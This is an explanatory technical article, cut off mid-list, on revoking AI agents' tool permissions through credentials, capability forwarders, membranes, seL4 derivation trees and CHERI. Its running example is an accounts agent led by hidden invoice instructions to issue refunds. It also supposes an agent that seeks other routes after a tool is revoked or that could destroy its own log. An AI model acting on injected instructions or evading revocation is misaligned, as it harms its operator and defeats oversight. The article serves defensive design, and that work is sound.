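# Revoking AI agents' tool permissions and certifying that they cannot be reused

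## What revoking an agent's permission has to achieve

Revoking a permission means withdrawing it so that later attempts to use it fail. Every computer system with more than one user needs a way to do this, because staff leave and passwords leak. More recently, AI agents have been given permissions too. An agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading a file, making a payment or starting another program. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it can access.

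*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates revoking an agent's permissions as harder than offboarding an employee. Operators also have more reasons to revoke than a personnel department does. The paper's list of triggers includes the end of a task, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential, poisoned memory (hostile material stored where the agent will read it again) and a detected injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent processes). Much of the difficulty arises because several of these come up in the middle of a job, when the agent has already handed work to other systems.

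### How a tool call takes effect

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or move money by itself. To act, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and supplies the arguments, and other software executes the request. *Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, distinguishes client tools, which the developer's own application runs, from server tools, which Anthropic runs. It notes that with server tools the model may search the web or run code several times before returning a response, without involving the developer's application. An operator's own software therefore does not handle every call its agent makes.

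The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which servers offer tools to language models, divides the work in the same way (*Tools*, 2026). The model selects a tool, a client program sends the server the tool's name and arguments, and the server must apply access controls. Under MCP's authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client attaches an access token on behalf of the person or organisation that owns the resource, and a protected server accepts requests based on that token. The token is a type of credential, which is a secret or signed statement that a service accepts as proof of permission.

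The enforcement point is the component that accepts or refuses a call when it would take effect. For a file in cloud storage, it belongs to the cloud provider; for an MCP tool, it is normally the server. Revocation succeeds only if the enforcement point refuses calls it previously accepted. Removing a tool from the list the model sees, or telling the model not to use it, changes which calls the model is likely to make, but not which calls the enforcement point will accept.

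An agent can use a service without the model receiving the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which a custodian program holds the service credentials, checks that the agent has a valid grant and then executes the matching operation. This leaves fewer copies of the credentials to track down later and gives the operator one place to refuse requests.

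### Lists at the resource, capabilities at the holder

Systems record permission either with the resource or with the user or program that holds it. An access control list is stored with the resource and names the users or programs that may use it. A capability is stored with the holder and is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept that the two can describe the same table of who may do what, but argue that the similarity ends once permissions start to change, as they do in revocation.

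With a list, the operator can revoke a permission by editing the entry at the resource, without the holder's cooperation. But in practice the entries name something broad, such as a user account, rather than a single running program, so removing an account from the list cuts off everything that runs under it. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar problem with roles, which are named sets of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the procedure denies access to all current users of the role. If the accounts department's agent and nightly backup share a role, revoking the agent's sessions also stops the backup.

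Capabilities allow narrower revocation, because each running program can hold its own. But only the holder can delete its reference to the resource. Miller and colleagues address this with a forwarder, an object placed between the holder and the resource that passes calls on until someone disables it.

Lists also tend to go with what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a particular credential. Their standard example of the danger is a compiler that has permission to write to a billing file called BILL. A user names BILL as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrites the bills, using a permission it held for another purpose. An agent whose software attaches the same powerful credential to every request is open to the same mistake,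 since a file name in a malicious document is enough to direct that credential at the wrong file. Ambient authority also complicates revocation, because a request that names no particular grant may still succeed under a second grant after the operator has withdrawn the first.

Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* classes API keys as bearer tokens and says that sending them with each request makes them more likely to be exposed or logged. A bearer token resembles a capability in that possession is enough to use it. But a bearer token can be sent to anyone over any channel that carries text, whereas programs in an object-capability system can act only through references they hold and can pass those references only to programs they can already reach. Miller and colleagues think the old belief that capabilities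 are irrevocable comes partly from picturing them as copyable keys like bearer tokens. Nobody can recall the copies of a bearer token, so revoking one means getting every server that might accept it to refuse it.

Whether a string is a bearer token can depend on the server that receives it. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool that keeps state between calls, such as an open shopping basket, returns an identifier, or handle, for the model to include in later calls. On a server that authenticates its callers, MCP treats this handle as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it. On a server without authentication, the handle works for anyone who has it.

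### An accounts agent and its carriers

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to find and refund overcharged customers. The agent reads invoices from an AWS storage bucket. To get access, its software assumes a role and receives temporary credentials, which last for AWS's default of one hour (an administrator can allow up to twelve). The agent uses an API key to send scanned pages to a Google service. It issues single refunds through a refund tool, an MCP server that the company hosts. For larger batches, it queues refund jobs for a sub-agent, which processes them with its own credential for the refund tool. The customer-service desk also sends jobs to this sub-agent, under a separate permission.

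One morning the operator finds that a supplier's invoice contained hidden instructions, and decides to revoke everything the accounts agent has. The credentials in the agent's memory are only part of what has to go. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word carrier for anything, stored or running, that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority. The accounts agent has at least these:

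| Carrier | Where it sits | What remains possible after the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary credentials of the AWS role session | The agent's process, perhaps also a cache file on disk | Reading invoices until the session expires |
| A second role session opened with the first | Any program that received it | Reading under a separate expiry time |
| Google API key | Configuration files, perhaps logs | Calling the Google service |
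| Access token for the refund tool | The agent's MCP client | Issuing new refunds |
| Refund jobs | The queue | A refund whenever the sub-agent picks one up |
| The sub-agent's own credential | The sub-agent's process | Refunds on any job it receives |
| Retry timers for failed refunds | A scheduler | A repeated attempt, hours later |
| A refund reserved but not yet final | The payment provider | Completion, perhaps without another check |

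### Five questions behind one promise

The operator would like to promise that nobody can use the revoked permissions again. To make that promise honestly, it needs an answer to each of these:

1. Does every enforcement point refuse the credential?
2. Do they also refuse copies of it, and credentials derived from it?
3. Can work that some system accepted before the revocation still take effect?
4. Can the agent, or anyone else, obtain the permission again?
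5. How would anyone know?

One server may refuse a revoked permission while another still accepts it, because large services keep permission records on many machines. The propagation delay is the time between recording a revocation and applying it at every enforcement point. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured delays of up to about 23 minutes for the kind of key the accounts agent uses. Access can also depend on more than one list of permissions. An AWS bucket may have its own policy, and according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, any access that policy allows remains after permissions are removed from the role, unless someone adds an explicit denial.

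Revoking a bearer token also revokes every copy of it, because a server cannot tell the copies from the original. Credentials derived from the token must be dealt with separately. For example, a program with one AWS role's credentials may be able to use them to assume another role. The session's name can change when it does, so a rule that denies access to the old name can miss the new session. AWS offers a "source identity" that stays the same across role changes, but it helps only if someone set it when the first session began.

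Nor is it obvious which descendants ought to lose access. The sub-agent has two sources of authority, and the operator means to withdraw one. *VERA* (2026) models delegation as a graph $G$ whose edges are individual grants, and under its main policy a program stays authorized as long as at least one valid path still leads to it from a root, that is, an original source of authority. Withdrawing the grant $e$ should then cut off exactly

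$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

the programs that a root could reach before the withdrawal and cannot reach after it. The sub-agent is outside this set because the path from the customer-service desk survives. Without that second path it would be inside. *VERA* presents the rule as one common policy among several. A company that requires two approvals for each refund, for instance, would want the loss of either one to be enough.

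If the sub-agent stays in service, its queue has to be dealt with. Zhu and Wang describe a very similar case, in which work under one permission has left a message in a durable queue and a reservation with a provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. All three observations are correct, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect. Here the effect would be a refund requested in the hidden instructions, paid out under a sub-agent credential that nobody had any reason to revoke. Quiescence is the state in which no path from earlier work to such an effect remains.

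A revoked permission can be easy to get back. When an administrator revokes a role's sessions, AWS denies access to sessions that began before the revocation or within roughly 30 seconds after it, but not to later ones. Legitimate users have to request new credentials, and the accounts agent's software can do the same unless the operator also removes its right to assume the role. A deleted Google API key can be recovered for 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Class ApiKeysClient (0.3.0)*. Revoked access can also return through a different tool or a changed one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an agent approved for one tool may later gain others, or a tool server may change its descriptions, and that either change widens what the agent can do without any new code.

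The operator's console may not show whether a revocation has worked. Leon found that Google's console stopped showing a deleted key while some servers still accepted it. The console also grouped rejected requests from all deleted keys under a single label, so an investigator could not tell which key someone was trying. An operator can sometimes do without such records. If the refund tool checks one database on every call, and refunds can only happen through the tool, then removing the accounts agent from the database is guaranteed to end its direct refunds, even if nobody is monitoring them. An operator that cannot see how the service works inside has to infer from logs and tests whether access has ended, and sometimes they are not enough to tell. Zhu and Wang allow for this with three possible verdicts: shown to be closed, shown to be open, and indeterminate. In their scheme, an indeterminate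 verdict never becomes "shown to be closed" just because a long time has passed.

### Stopping the process, and undoing what it did

Killing the agent's process is the obvious and sensible response to the bad invoice because it stops further calls from that process, but it leaves all five questions unanswered. AWS still accepts the session credentials, and its command-line tool, if the agent used it, keeps a copy on disk until they expire. A second role session elsewhere is unaffected, and the refund jobs stay in the queue. If a supervisor program restarts the agent, as supervisors commonly do after a crash, the new process can assume the role again. A lack of new log entries is little evidence that the permission is gone, because an unused permission produces none either.

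Revoking an agent's permission to use a tool does not stop the agent's process. An agent that has lost its refund tool may keep running, read whatever it can still access, and try other ways to issue refunds. In an incident, the operator will usually want to revoke the permission and stop the process.

Neither one reverses anything. Zhu and Wang's guarantee does not cover rolling back effects that a provider had already committed or erasing information already observed. Revocation therefore does not recover refunds that have already gone out, and revoking access to the bucket prevents only future reads. Invoices the agent has already read may persist in its conversation history, its memory files and its messages to the sub-agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents acting inside a user's account, proposes that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated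 execution and trigger duties to delete data or limit its retention. A user could reasonably want all of these, but only invalidating credentials is revocation in the strict sense. Stopping pending work requires action at the queue and the payment provider, and deletion depends on whoever has the copies. Recovering a wrongly paid refund is a new transaction that needs its own working permission, so the operator should hold that permission separately, out of the agent's reach, before revoking the rest.

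## Revocation in object-capability systems

In an object-capability system, programs act only through references called capabilities, and an operator can revoke an agent's access to a tool in two ways. The operator can put a forwarder between the agent and the tool when first granting access, and switch the forwarder off later. Alternatively, the operating system can record every copy of a capability in a derivation tree and delete the copies on request. Both methods must be set up before the agent starts work.

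Papers on forwarders use human names for programs. In the accounts department's case, Alice is the operator's control program, Carol is the refund tool, Bob is the accounts agent, and Ted is the sub-agent Bob passes work to.

### The forwarder

If Alice sent Bob a plain reference to Carol, Bob would have full access to Carol indefinitely. Miller and colleagues describe how Alice can avoid this with a pair of small objects, F (the forwarding facet) and R (the revoking facet):

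1. Alice creates F and R, and gives R a pointer to Carol.
2. Alice sends Bob a reference to F and keeps R.
3. Bob sends refund requests to F, which passes them through R to Carol, so Bob can use F as if it were Carol.
4. To revoke, Alice tells R to stop forwarding. R drops its pointer to Carol, and F becomes useless.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give working code in E, a programming language built around object capabilities. In outline:

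```
make_forwarder(target):
    F:  on any message m
            if target is empty, fail
            otherwise send m to target and return the answer
    R:  on revoke()
            set target to empty
    return F and R
```

F and R share the variable `target`, which no other program can read. F forwards any message without interpreting it, so the same few lines of code work for every tool.

Suppose Bob passes its access to Ted. Bob has never held a reference to Carol, so it can only give Ted F, and Ted's requests also go through F. When Alice invokes R, requests from Bob, Ted and anyone to whom Ted passed F all fail, even if Alice does not know that Ted exists. If the customer-service desk gave Ted a separate forwarder, that one continues to work. To cut off Ted but keep Bob, someone must have given Ted a second forwarder that points to F, instead of F itself. Forwarders can be stacked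 in this way without the owner of one knowing about the others.

On a single machine, revocation takes effect with the next message, because no other server has a copy of the permission that needs updating. Requests that F has already delivered to Carol are unaffected. Miller and Shapiro say that E's guarantees are somewhat weaker when references cross between machines, where a lost connection can also look like a revocation. Miller, replying to Karp (2026) in *Comparing capability systems*, explains that E has "live" references, which break permanently when a connection times out, and "sturdy" references, which a program can exchange for a new live one. An agent with a sturdy reference can reconnect after an outage. If Alice wants the revocation to last, the sturdy reference must lead to F, not directly to Carol.

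Redell described this method in 1974, and the CAP-III system later implemented it. Critics worried that long chains of forwarders would slow a system down, and one of them, Karger, suggested that the hardware could cache the end of each chain. Miller and colleagues report that KeyKOS and EROS, two capability-based operating systems, both use this optimization. A system that caches the end of a chain must clear that entry on revocation, or it will keep delivering requests to Carol. When Miller and colleagues restated the method with F and R in 2003, researchers were still publishing claims that capabilities could not be revoked.

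### When a reply contains a direct reference

A forwarder controls only the calls that pass through it. Suppose the refund tool, Carol, has an operation that opens a new case and returns a reference to Carol for follow-up requests. If Bob calls this operation through F, and F returns the reply unchanged, Bob gets a direct reference to Carol that R cannot disable. Miller and Shapiro note in a footnote that the simple forwarder depends on Alice assuming that Carol will not give clients direct access to herself. An operator would have to check that assumption for each tool, and again whenever the tool changed. A reference to some other object through which Bob could issue refunds would be just as harmful.

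A membrane is a forwarder that also wraps every reference passing through it. Yang (2013) traces the pattern to a figure by Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on how separately written programs can cooperate without harming each other. The rule for anything that crosses the membrane is roughly this:

```
cross(x):
    if x is plain data, let it through
    if x is a wrapper returning to the side its target came from, unwrap it
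    otherwise return a new forwarder to x, which
        fails if the membrane has been revoked
        applies cross() to every argument and every answer
```

When Carol's reply contains a reference to Carol, the membrane gives Bob a new forwarder in place of that reference. Every forwarder that the membrane creates checks the same switch, so Alice can disable them all at once.

The membrane has to wrap references passed in both directions. Bob may give Carol a reference to one of Bob's objects so that Carol can call it when a refund completes. If the membrane didn't wrap that reference, Carol could call the object directly and pass Bob an unwrapped reference to Carol.

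If Bob returns a wrapped case object to Carol, the membrane removes the wrapper so that Carol gets its own object back. Yang points out that this unwrapping skips the security checks, which is acceptable only because the unwrapped object cannot be reached from outside its own domain.

Plain data, including text, crosses a membrane unwrapped. If the refund tool returns an API key or a web address containing a secret token, the membrane passes it to Bob, who can still use it after the revocation. A membrane is therefore reliable only where references are the sole way to gain access, but most services that agents use today also accept bearer tokens.

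### Capabilities as keys and capabilities as objects

Miller and colleagues quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell's 2001 claim that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Whether this is correct depends on what a capability is.

In an object-capability system, every resource is an object that can receive messages. Alice can therefore give Bob revocable access to Carol by giving him a forwarder, an object that passes his messages to Carol until Alice shuts it off. Miller and colleagues accept that capabilities cannot be revoked this way if they are modelled as copyable keys to locked rooms. The forwarder has to stand in for the resource, and in that model a person who fetches things from a room cannot stand in for the room.

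Some real systems follow the key model. Miller and colleagues give the example of SPKI, in which a signed certificate grants access and its holder can give copies to anyone. They add that a service could in principle both accept and hold such certificates, as a forwarder would, but they had not heard of anyone doing this. Certificates may become common for AI agents. Karp belongs to a working group that is writing a specification for delegating permissions to and between agents, and he expects the group to choose zcaps, a format based on signed certificates. If the holder of a zcap can copy it freely, as with SPKI, revocation will depend on the services that accept it.

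The claim is partly true even for object references, because when Alice invokes R, no capability disappears and Bob still holds F. Miller and Shapiro explain the disagreement by distinguishing permission, which covers what a program can do to objects it can access directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. Bob never had permission to access Carol, only to send messages to F, which gave it authority over Carol for as long as F forwarded them. Miller and Shapiro say that analyses that found revocation impossible had considered only permissions, and that nobody who claimed it was impossible had found a flaw in Redell's method.

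The distinction complicates audits. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of every program with permission to access a compromised object. Bob would not be on the list for Carol, because he reaches Carol only through F. So an operator that followed good practice and put a forwarder in front of every tool would get a nearly useless list. After the revocation, an inventory of Bob's references would still include F, without showing that F no longer works. To interpret these records, the auditor must know what the forwarder's code does, and the forwarder above is short enough to check by reading.

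In a 2015 debate on a cryptography mailing list, Nico Williams objected that auditing capabilities means examining the running state of entire systems. Arcieri (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied that this assumes a system without confinement or revocation. Confinement lets an auditor rule out programs that could not have obtained a reference, but it does not produce a list of those that did, which an access control list gives directly.

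### Confinement

Invoking R cuts off everyone who relies on F, but Bob might have another route to Carol. To rule this out, the operator needs to know who could have given Bob a second reference. Under object-capability rules, a program can get a reference only by starting with it, creating the object, or receiving it in a message. Two groups of programs with no references between them can therefore never become connected, because no program can pass a reference from one to the other. Miller and colleagues call a group isolated in this way "confined".

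An operator can check whether Bob can obtain the reference by drawing a graph of who holds which references, without reading the programs. Miller and Shapiro describe the answer as a reliable "no" if the graph contains no route from Bob to the reference, and a "maybe" if it contains one.

The check is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of what Bob held at the start. Miller and Shapiro's solution is a factory, an object that contains a program's code and no references to anything outside. The customer uses the supplier's factory to start the program and supplies every reference the new program will have. An operator could start an agent this way and put each of those references behind a forwarder. The operator could not do this with an agent that another company already runs as an online service, because it cannot see what that agent is connected to.

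The belief that capability systems cannot confine anything goes back to a 1984 argument by Boebert. In his example, a low-security program writes a capability into a memory segment as data, and a high-security program reads it and uses it to leak secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works where programs can store capabilities as ordinary data. It fails in KeyKOS and EROS, where reading data and reading a capability are different operations and the system can permit one without the other. An agent whose access token sits in its conversation history has the weakness Boebert described, since anyone who can read the text can use the token.

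A program that has lost its reference to an object may still be able to affect that object through another program. Suppose Alice has revoked Bob's access to Carol, but Bob can still send messages to Ted, which has its own reference to Carol from the customer-service desk. Bob can then use Carol indirectly by asking Ted for a refund. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Bob no longer has permission but still has authority through Ted. The operator must either cut the connection from Bob to Ted or have Ted check which department's permission covers each job. Miller and Shapiro leave out covert channels, in which programs signal to each other through side effects such as timing.

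### The derivation tree in seL4

An operating system can delete the capabilities themselves if it knows where they all are. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel cut down to a few basic services. The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) explains that the kernel stores capabilities in tables of numbered slots, and that a program uses a capability by giving the address of its slot. Since programs never handle capabilities directly, they cannot make copies that the kernel does not know about.

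A program can copy a capability or "mint" a new one from it, with the same rights or fewer. If the program requests more rights than the source has, the kernel silently reduces the request. The kernel records in the derivation tree which capability each new one came from. Deleting a capability removes only that one, while revoking it leaves it in place and deletes every capability derived from it, in every program on the machine.

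The tree is shallower than one might expect. An ordinary original capability can have one level of descendants, and a copy of a descendant becomes its sibling rather than its child. Endpoints, through which programs send messages to a service, allow one more level. The holder of the original endpoint capability can mint versions marked with a number, called a badge, and each badged version can have copies of its own. Suppose the refund service uses one badge for each department:

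```
E   original endpoint capability, held by the refund service
├── A   badge 1 (accounts), held by the control program
│   ├── A1   held by the accounts agent
│   └── A2   copy of A1, which the agent gave to the sub-agent
└── D   badge 2 (customer service), held by the control program
    └── D1   held by the sub-agent
```

| Operation | Capabilities deleted | Who can still request refunds |
|---|---|---|
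| Revoke A | A1, A2 | The sub-agent, for customer service |
| Delete A1 | A1 | The sub-agent, for both departments |
| Revoke A1 | None | Everyone |
| Revoke E | A, A1, A2, D, D1 | Nobody, until the refund service issues a new capability |

Revoking A does what the operator wants, but the control program still holds A afterwards and could copy it to the agent again. It should therefore delete A if the agent is never to have access again. Revoking A1 achieves nothing because A2 is its sibling, so the agent cannot take back what it gave the sub-agent. If the refund service had given every client a plain copy of E instead, all the copies would be siblings and the service could only revoke them together. Grants can be revoked separately only if someone minted a separate badge for each one in advance.

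Direct references in replies cause trouble here too. If the refund service's reply included a copy of E, the kernel would record the copy as a child of E, so revoking A would not revoke it. Revoking E would, an option that a plain forwarder lacks, but it would also cut off customer service.

The tree also controls when the kernel can reuse memory. Programs create kernel objects from regions of unused memory, and the capabilities for the new objects become children of the capability for the region. The kernel lets a program reuse a region only when no capability to any object inside it remains. Otherwise an old capability for a deleted object could give access to whatever replaced it. CHERI, a processor design with capabilities in hardware, has to prevent the same mistake in ordinary program memory. To reclaim a region in seL4, a program revokes the region's capability, which deletes all the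 capabilities derived from it. The kernel clears the region when a program next allocates from it, so the old contents may stay in memory until then.

Grosvenor and Walker list two cases in which a revoke operation stops partway. In one, it deletes the last capability to the thread carrying it out, or the storage that contains that capability. In the other, it deletes the storage that holds the capability it is revoking. They advise designers to rule out both. For the accounts department, this means keeping the control program and its storage outside the branches that program might revoke. Page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, need separate attention. Revoking the capability for a page table unmaps the memory but leaves the program's capabilities for that memory intact, so the program may be able to map it again elsewhere.

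A message that is already being sent can also go through after a revocation. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues explain in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that the kernel checks a capability when a program starts to send a message but, for performance reasons, not again when the message arrives. If the refund service is busy, a request from the accounts agent can wait at the endpoint and may complete after the control program has deleted A1. seL4 has a separate operation that cancels all waiting messages with a given badge. The control program should revoke the capability before it cancels the messages, because otherwise the agent could start another message in between.

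### Who must not be able to revoke

A program that can revoke a resource can also disrupt other programs that are using it. In seL4, a program that provides memory to another and keeps the parent capability can take the memory back at any time. Burtsev (2025) raised this on the seL4 developers' mailing list with the example of a device driver that several clients share. Each client lends the driver some memory for exchanging data and could withdraw it while the driver is using it. Similarly, an agent that provided the memory for its own activity log could destroy the log.

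Gerwin Klein, a co-author of the integrity proof, answered that anyone who depends on a resource must trust whoever can destroy it. He said that in most high-assurance systems built on seL4, no component has the authority to revoke another's memory once the system has started, and the proof guarantees that none can acquire it. If a system needs to revoke memory while running, the components with that authority need their own proof. Klein would never give the authority to something as large as Linux, and suggested a small management program that acts on requests from Linux. An agent is a worse candidate than Linux because it may follow instructions hidden in an invoice. It should not hold R or any capability from which the operator's capabilities are derived.

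Sewell and colleagues note that a program that sends a capability to another program can later revoke it by removing it from the recipient's storage. So if the accounts agent supplied a capability that the sub-agent needed for customer-service jobs, the accounts agent could interrupt those jobs by removing that capability.

Burtsev also asked whether anyone needs fine-grained revocation, since a system can terminate a whole process instead. The accounts department's sub-agent is one case where fine-grained revocation would help, because terminating the sub-agent would also stop customer service's refunds. But a company could instead run a separate sub-agent for each department and stop only the one it needed to, which would be simpler if the extra processes used few resources.

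### What the seL4 proofs establish

*A Verified Shared Capability Model* (Boyton, 2009) proves a confinement result for a simplified model of seL4. Two programs are connected if one can grant capabilities to the other, if they share storage for capabilities, or if a chain of such links joins them. In the model, no operation, including revoke, can connect existing programs that were not already connected. So if a revocation leaves the accounts agent unconnected to every program that holds a refund capability, the agent can never get one back. If the control program holds a refund capability and can still grant capabilities to the agent, the two remain connected, and the proof does not rule out the agent regaining a refund capability.

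While linking this model to a more detailed specification, Boyton and colleagues also found a flaw in how an early version of seL4 handled revocation. The kernel could be interrupted while one program was granting authority to another. If someone revoked the first program's authority during the interruption, the kernel resumed and completed the grant anyway. The developers fixed the problem.

Sewell and colleagues went further and proved two properties that hold for the kernel's C code. They start with a policy $P$, which divides the system into labelled components and lists the rights that each may have over the others. Let $\text{auth}(s)$ be all the authority that exists when the kernel is in state $s$, and let $\ell$ replace each program and object with the label of its component. The main condition is

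$$\ell(\text{auth}(s)) \subseteq P,$$

which says that nobody has more authority than the policy allows. Authority confinement means that if this holds before a program calls the kernel, it holds afterwards. Integrity means that the call changes only what the policy allows that program to change. Both results apply to one call at a time, and Sewell and colleagues show that they carry over to any sequence of calls.

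An operator could use these theorems to show that an agent cannot regain access. After revoking A and cancelling the waiting messages, the operator would write a new policy that gives the accounts agent no right to send to the refund endpoint, then check that the current state satisfies it. The definition of $\text{auth}(s)$ includes threads that are waiting to finish sending a message, so the check would fail if the operator had missed one. Once the check succeeds, no sequence of calls by the programs that the theorem covers can restore the agent's access.

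The theorem covers a program only if it does not have complete control over any other component. If one program can send capabilities to another, the policy must also treat the two as a single component. The accounts department's agent passed A2 to the sub-agent, so the two count as one component, which keeps access to refunds through D1. The theorem therefore cannot show that the agent has lost its access. For it to do so, the company would have to close the channel that carries capabilities between them, and could replace it with one that carries only data.

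The control program also fails the conditions, because its job is to change who has access. Sewell and colleagues' example, a network switch, contains a similar component. A small trusted manager shuts down a router, removes its access, starts a new one and connects it to a different network. They apply the theorem to everything except the manager, whose behaviour needs separate verification. Klein said in March 2025 that no ordinary program running on seL4 had a complete proof yet, except the one that sets up the system at startup.

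The proofs that apply to seL4 depend on the hardware. *Verified Configurations*, from the seL4 Foundation, lists the full set for the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board: functional correctness (the code does what its specification says), integrity, confidentiality, and correctness of the compiled program. It describes the security proofs for 64-bit Arm as in progress. RISC-V International reports a completed integrity proof for seL4 on RISC-V processors. In the foundation's *Supported platforms*, a platform marked "FC" has only the functional correctness proofs, while one marked "Verified" also has completed integrity and information flow proofs. An operator who wants to rely on the argument above needs a platform marked "Verified".

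The seL4 proofs leave out address translation for devices, debugging interfaces and the kernel's startup. They therefore do not cover a network card that can write directly to memory, unless the operator restrains it by other means. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, also warns that a system with a verified kernel can still fail to enforce isolation, because a poor design can give a program a capability it should not have. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a partial remedy for some configurations, in which developers specify the access each component should have and a verified startup program sets up the system to match.

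### Choosing between them

The derivation tree suits an operator that controls the whole machine and wants to delete revoked capabilities and reuse their memory. The tree covers only capabilities on that machine. Karp's working group ruled out seL4 and CHERI because the group's agents have to delegate across organisations.

An operator can place a forwarder in front of almost any tool, including one that another company runs, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the tool. Miller and Shapiro also mention forwarders that let only certain messages through, which an operator could use to let the agent look up refunds but not issue them. If a tool's replies may contain references, the operator needs a membrane.

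Each forwarder is another program to run. Karp says that forwarders always work but raise concerns about cost, resource use, resilience and performance. Agents add a further difficulty, he says, because they work out their approach as they go, so nobody knows in advance which forwarders they will need. He suggests that an agent might write its own. That could help the agent limit what it gives to sub-agents, but the agent would then hold R, so the operator would still need its own forwarder in front of anything it may want to revoke.

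### Objections from practice

The 2015 mailing-list debate was mostly about whether capabilities work outside research papers. In *Do capabilities work?*, Gutmann (2015) argued that users want results, such as keeping pay details within the payroll department, and that access control lists express most of these better. He said Unix and Windows use groups and permissions because they are the most practical approach. A few days later, he wrote of Miller and colleagues' paper that one could "demolish" any number of myths with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice or have already failed in deployment.

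Jerry Leichter thought the paper allowed capability systems to add clever extensions without considering that access control lists could do the same. As a test case, he proposed a file that only people currently working in Area 51 may use. A system with access control lists can check membership every time someone opens the file. Leichter did not see how a capability system could reasonably do this without recomputing everyone's capabilities whenever the membership changed.

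Laurie (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, answered that a capability system would normally use a program that holds the capabilities and decides on each request. To check every read and write, the system would use a proxy with access to the current membership list. The proxy is a forwarder that passes on a request only if the requester is still a member, so it revokes access as soon as someone leaves. Laurie conceded that the result looks like an access control list, since the policy is one. Frantz denied that the paper relied on extensions and pointed to Hydra, the Cambridge CAP computer and KeyKOS, all built in the 1970s.

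These replies answer Leichter's objection better than Gutmann's. Working systems show that revocation is possible, which is all Miller and colleagues set out to prove, but not that it works well at scale. Neither Frantz nor Laurie offered evidence that it does, and Gutmann did not name a forwarder or capability system that had failed. Klein later remarked that most high-assurance seL4 systems fix their authority at startup. This gives Gutmann's side some support, because it means the best-verified capability kernel has little record of revoking permissions while a system runs.

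Capabilities are also rare for historical reasons. Frantz (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, recalled that early time-sharing systems based security on the user because people ran programs they had written themselves and therefore trusted. That reasoning does not extend to an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and may act on their contents. Another contributor to *Do capabilities work?* (2015) blamed the difficulty of retrofitting, saying that adding capabilities to a system with ambient authority gives "the worst of both worlds". Operators of agents are likely to face this problem. If the accounts agent reaches the refund tool through a forwarder but can also run commands under the company's own user account, invoking R closes only the first route, and the agent can still issue refunds from the command line.

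## Revocation in capability hardware

Forwarders work in E because programs cannot make up references. In C and C++, programs reach memory through pointers, which are plain numbers, so faulty or malicious code can compute a pointer to anything in its process. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a set of processor extensions that replaces pointers with capabilities. An operator can use it to confine tool code to part of a program's memory and withdraw that access later. CHERI controls memory on one machine, so it helps with only some of an agent's permissions.

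### Pointers that carry permissions

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability takes up 128 bits, twice as much as an ordinary pointer. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) describes its contents as an address, the bounds of the memory it covers, a set of permitted operations and a type field. The processor also stores a one-bit validity tag for each capability, separate from the 128 bits. If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working. A program can make new capabilities from the ones it holds, but never with wider bounds or more permissions.

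Suppose the accounts agent's software reads scanned invoices with a parser written in C, and the same process keeps the Google API key in memory. The software can give the parser a capability that covers only one invoice. If a malicious invoice then makes the parser try to read past the end of the file, the processor blocks the read because it is outside the capability's bounds. On an ordinary processor, the same bug could expose the key.

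The parser can copy its capability to any memory it can write to, and CHERI, unlike seL4 with its derivation tree, keeps no record of the copies. *Cornucopia* (2020) explains that systems have traditionally revoked capabilities either through a table or by finding them in memory. With a table, the system looks up an entry each time a capability is used, and it can revoke the capability by changing that entry. CHERI's designers avoided tables because the lookups slow memory access. To revoke a CHERI capability, software therefore has to search memory for every copy.

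The tags make this search reliable because they distinguish real capabilities from numbers that look like them. The bounds help determine who may revoke a capability. A capability with narrow bounds must come from one with wider bounds. The memory allocator, the part of a program that hands out memory, keeps a capability for the whole heap (the region it hands out). In *Cornucopia Reloaded*, Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024) treat that capability as proof that the allocator may revoke any capability within the heap.

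### Use after free and use after reallocation

A C program allocates a block of memory with `malloc()` and releases it with `free()`. Pointers to the block still work afterward, and using one is a bug called use after free. If the allocator has since assigned the same memory to another part of the program, the bug is called use after reallocation.

Suppose the parser in the accounts agent's software secretly keeps a pointer to an invoice after the software has freed the memory that holds it. At first, the parser can only reread that invoice. If the allocator later uses the same memory to store the API key, the parser can read the key. Most work on revocation in CHERI aims to prevent old pointers from being used to access memory that has been reused, and the designs differ on whether they also prevent access to freed memory before it is reused.

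### Cornucopia Reloaded

Cornucopia Reloaded delays the reuse of freed memory until no valid pointer to it remains:

1. The program frees a block. The allocator puts the block in quarantine instead of reusing it.
2. The allocator marks the block in a shadow bitmap, a separate area of memory with one bit for every 16 bytes of address space.
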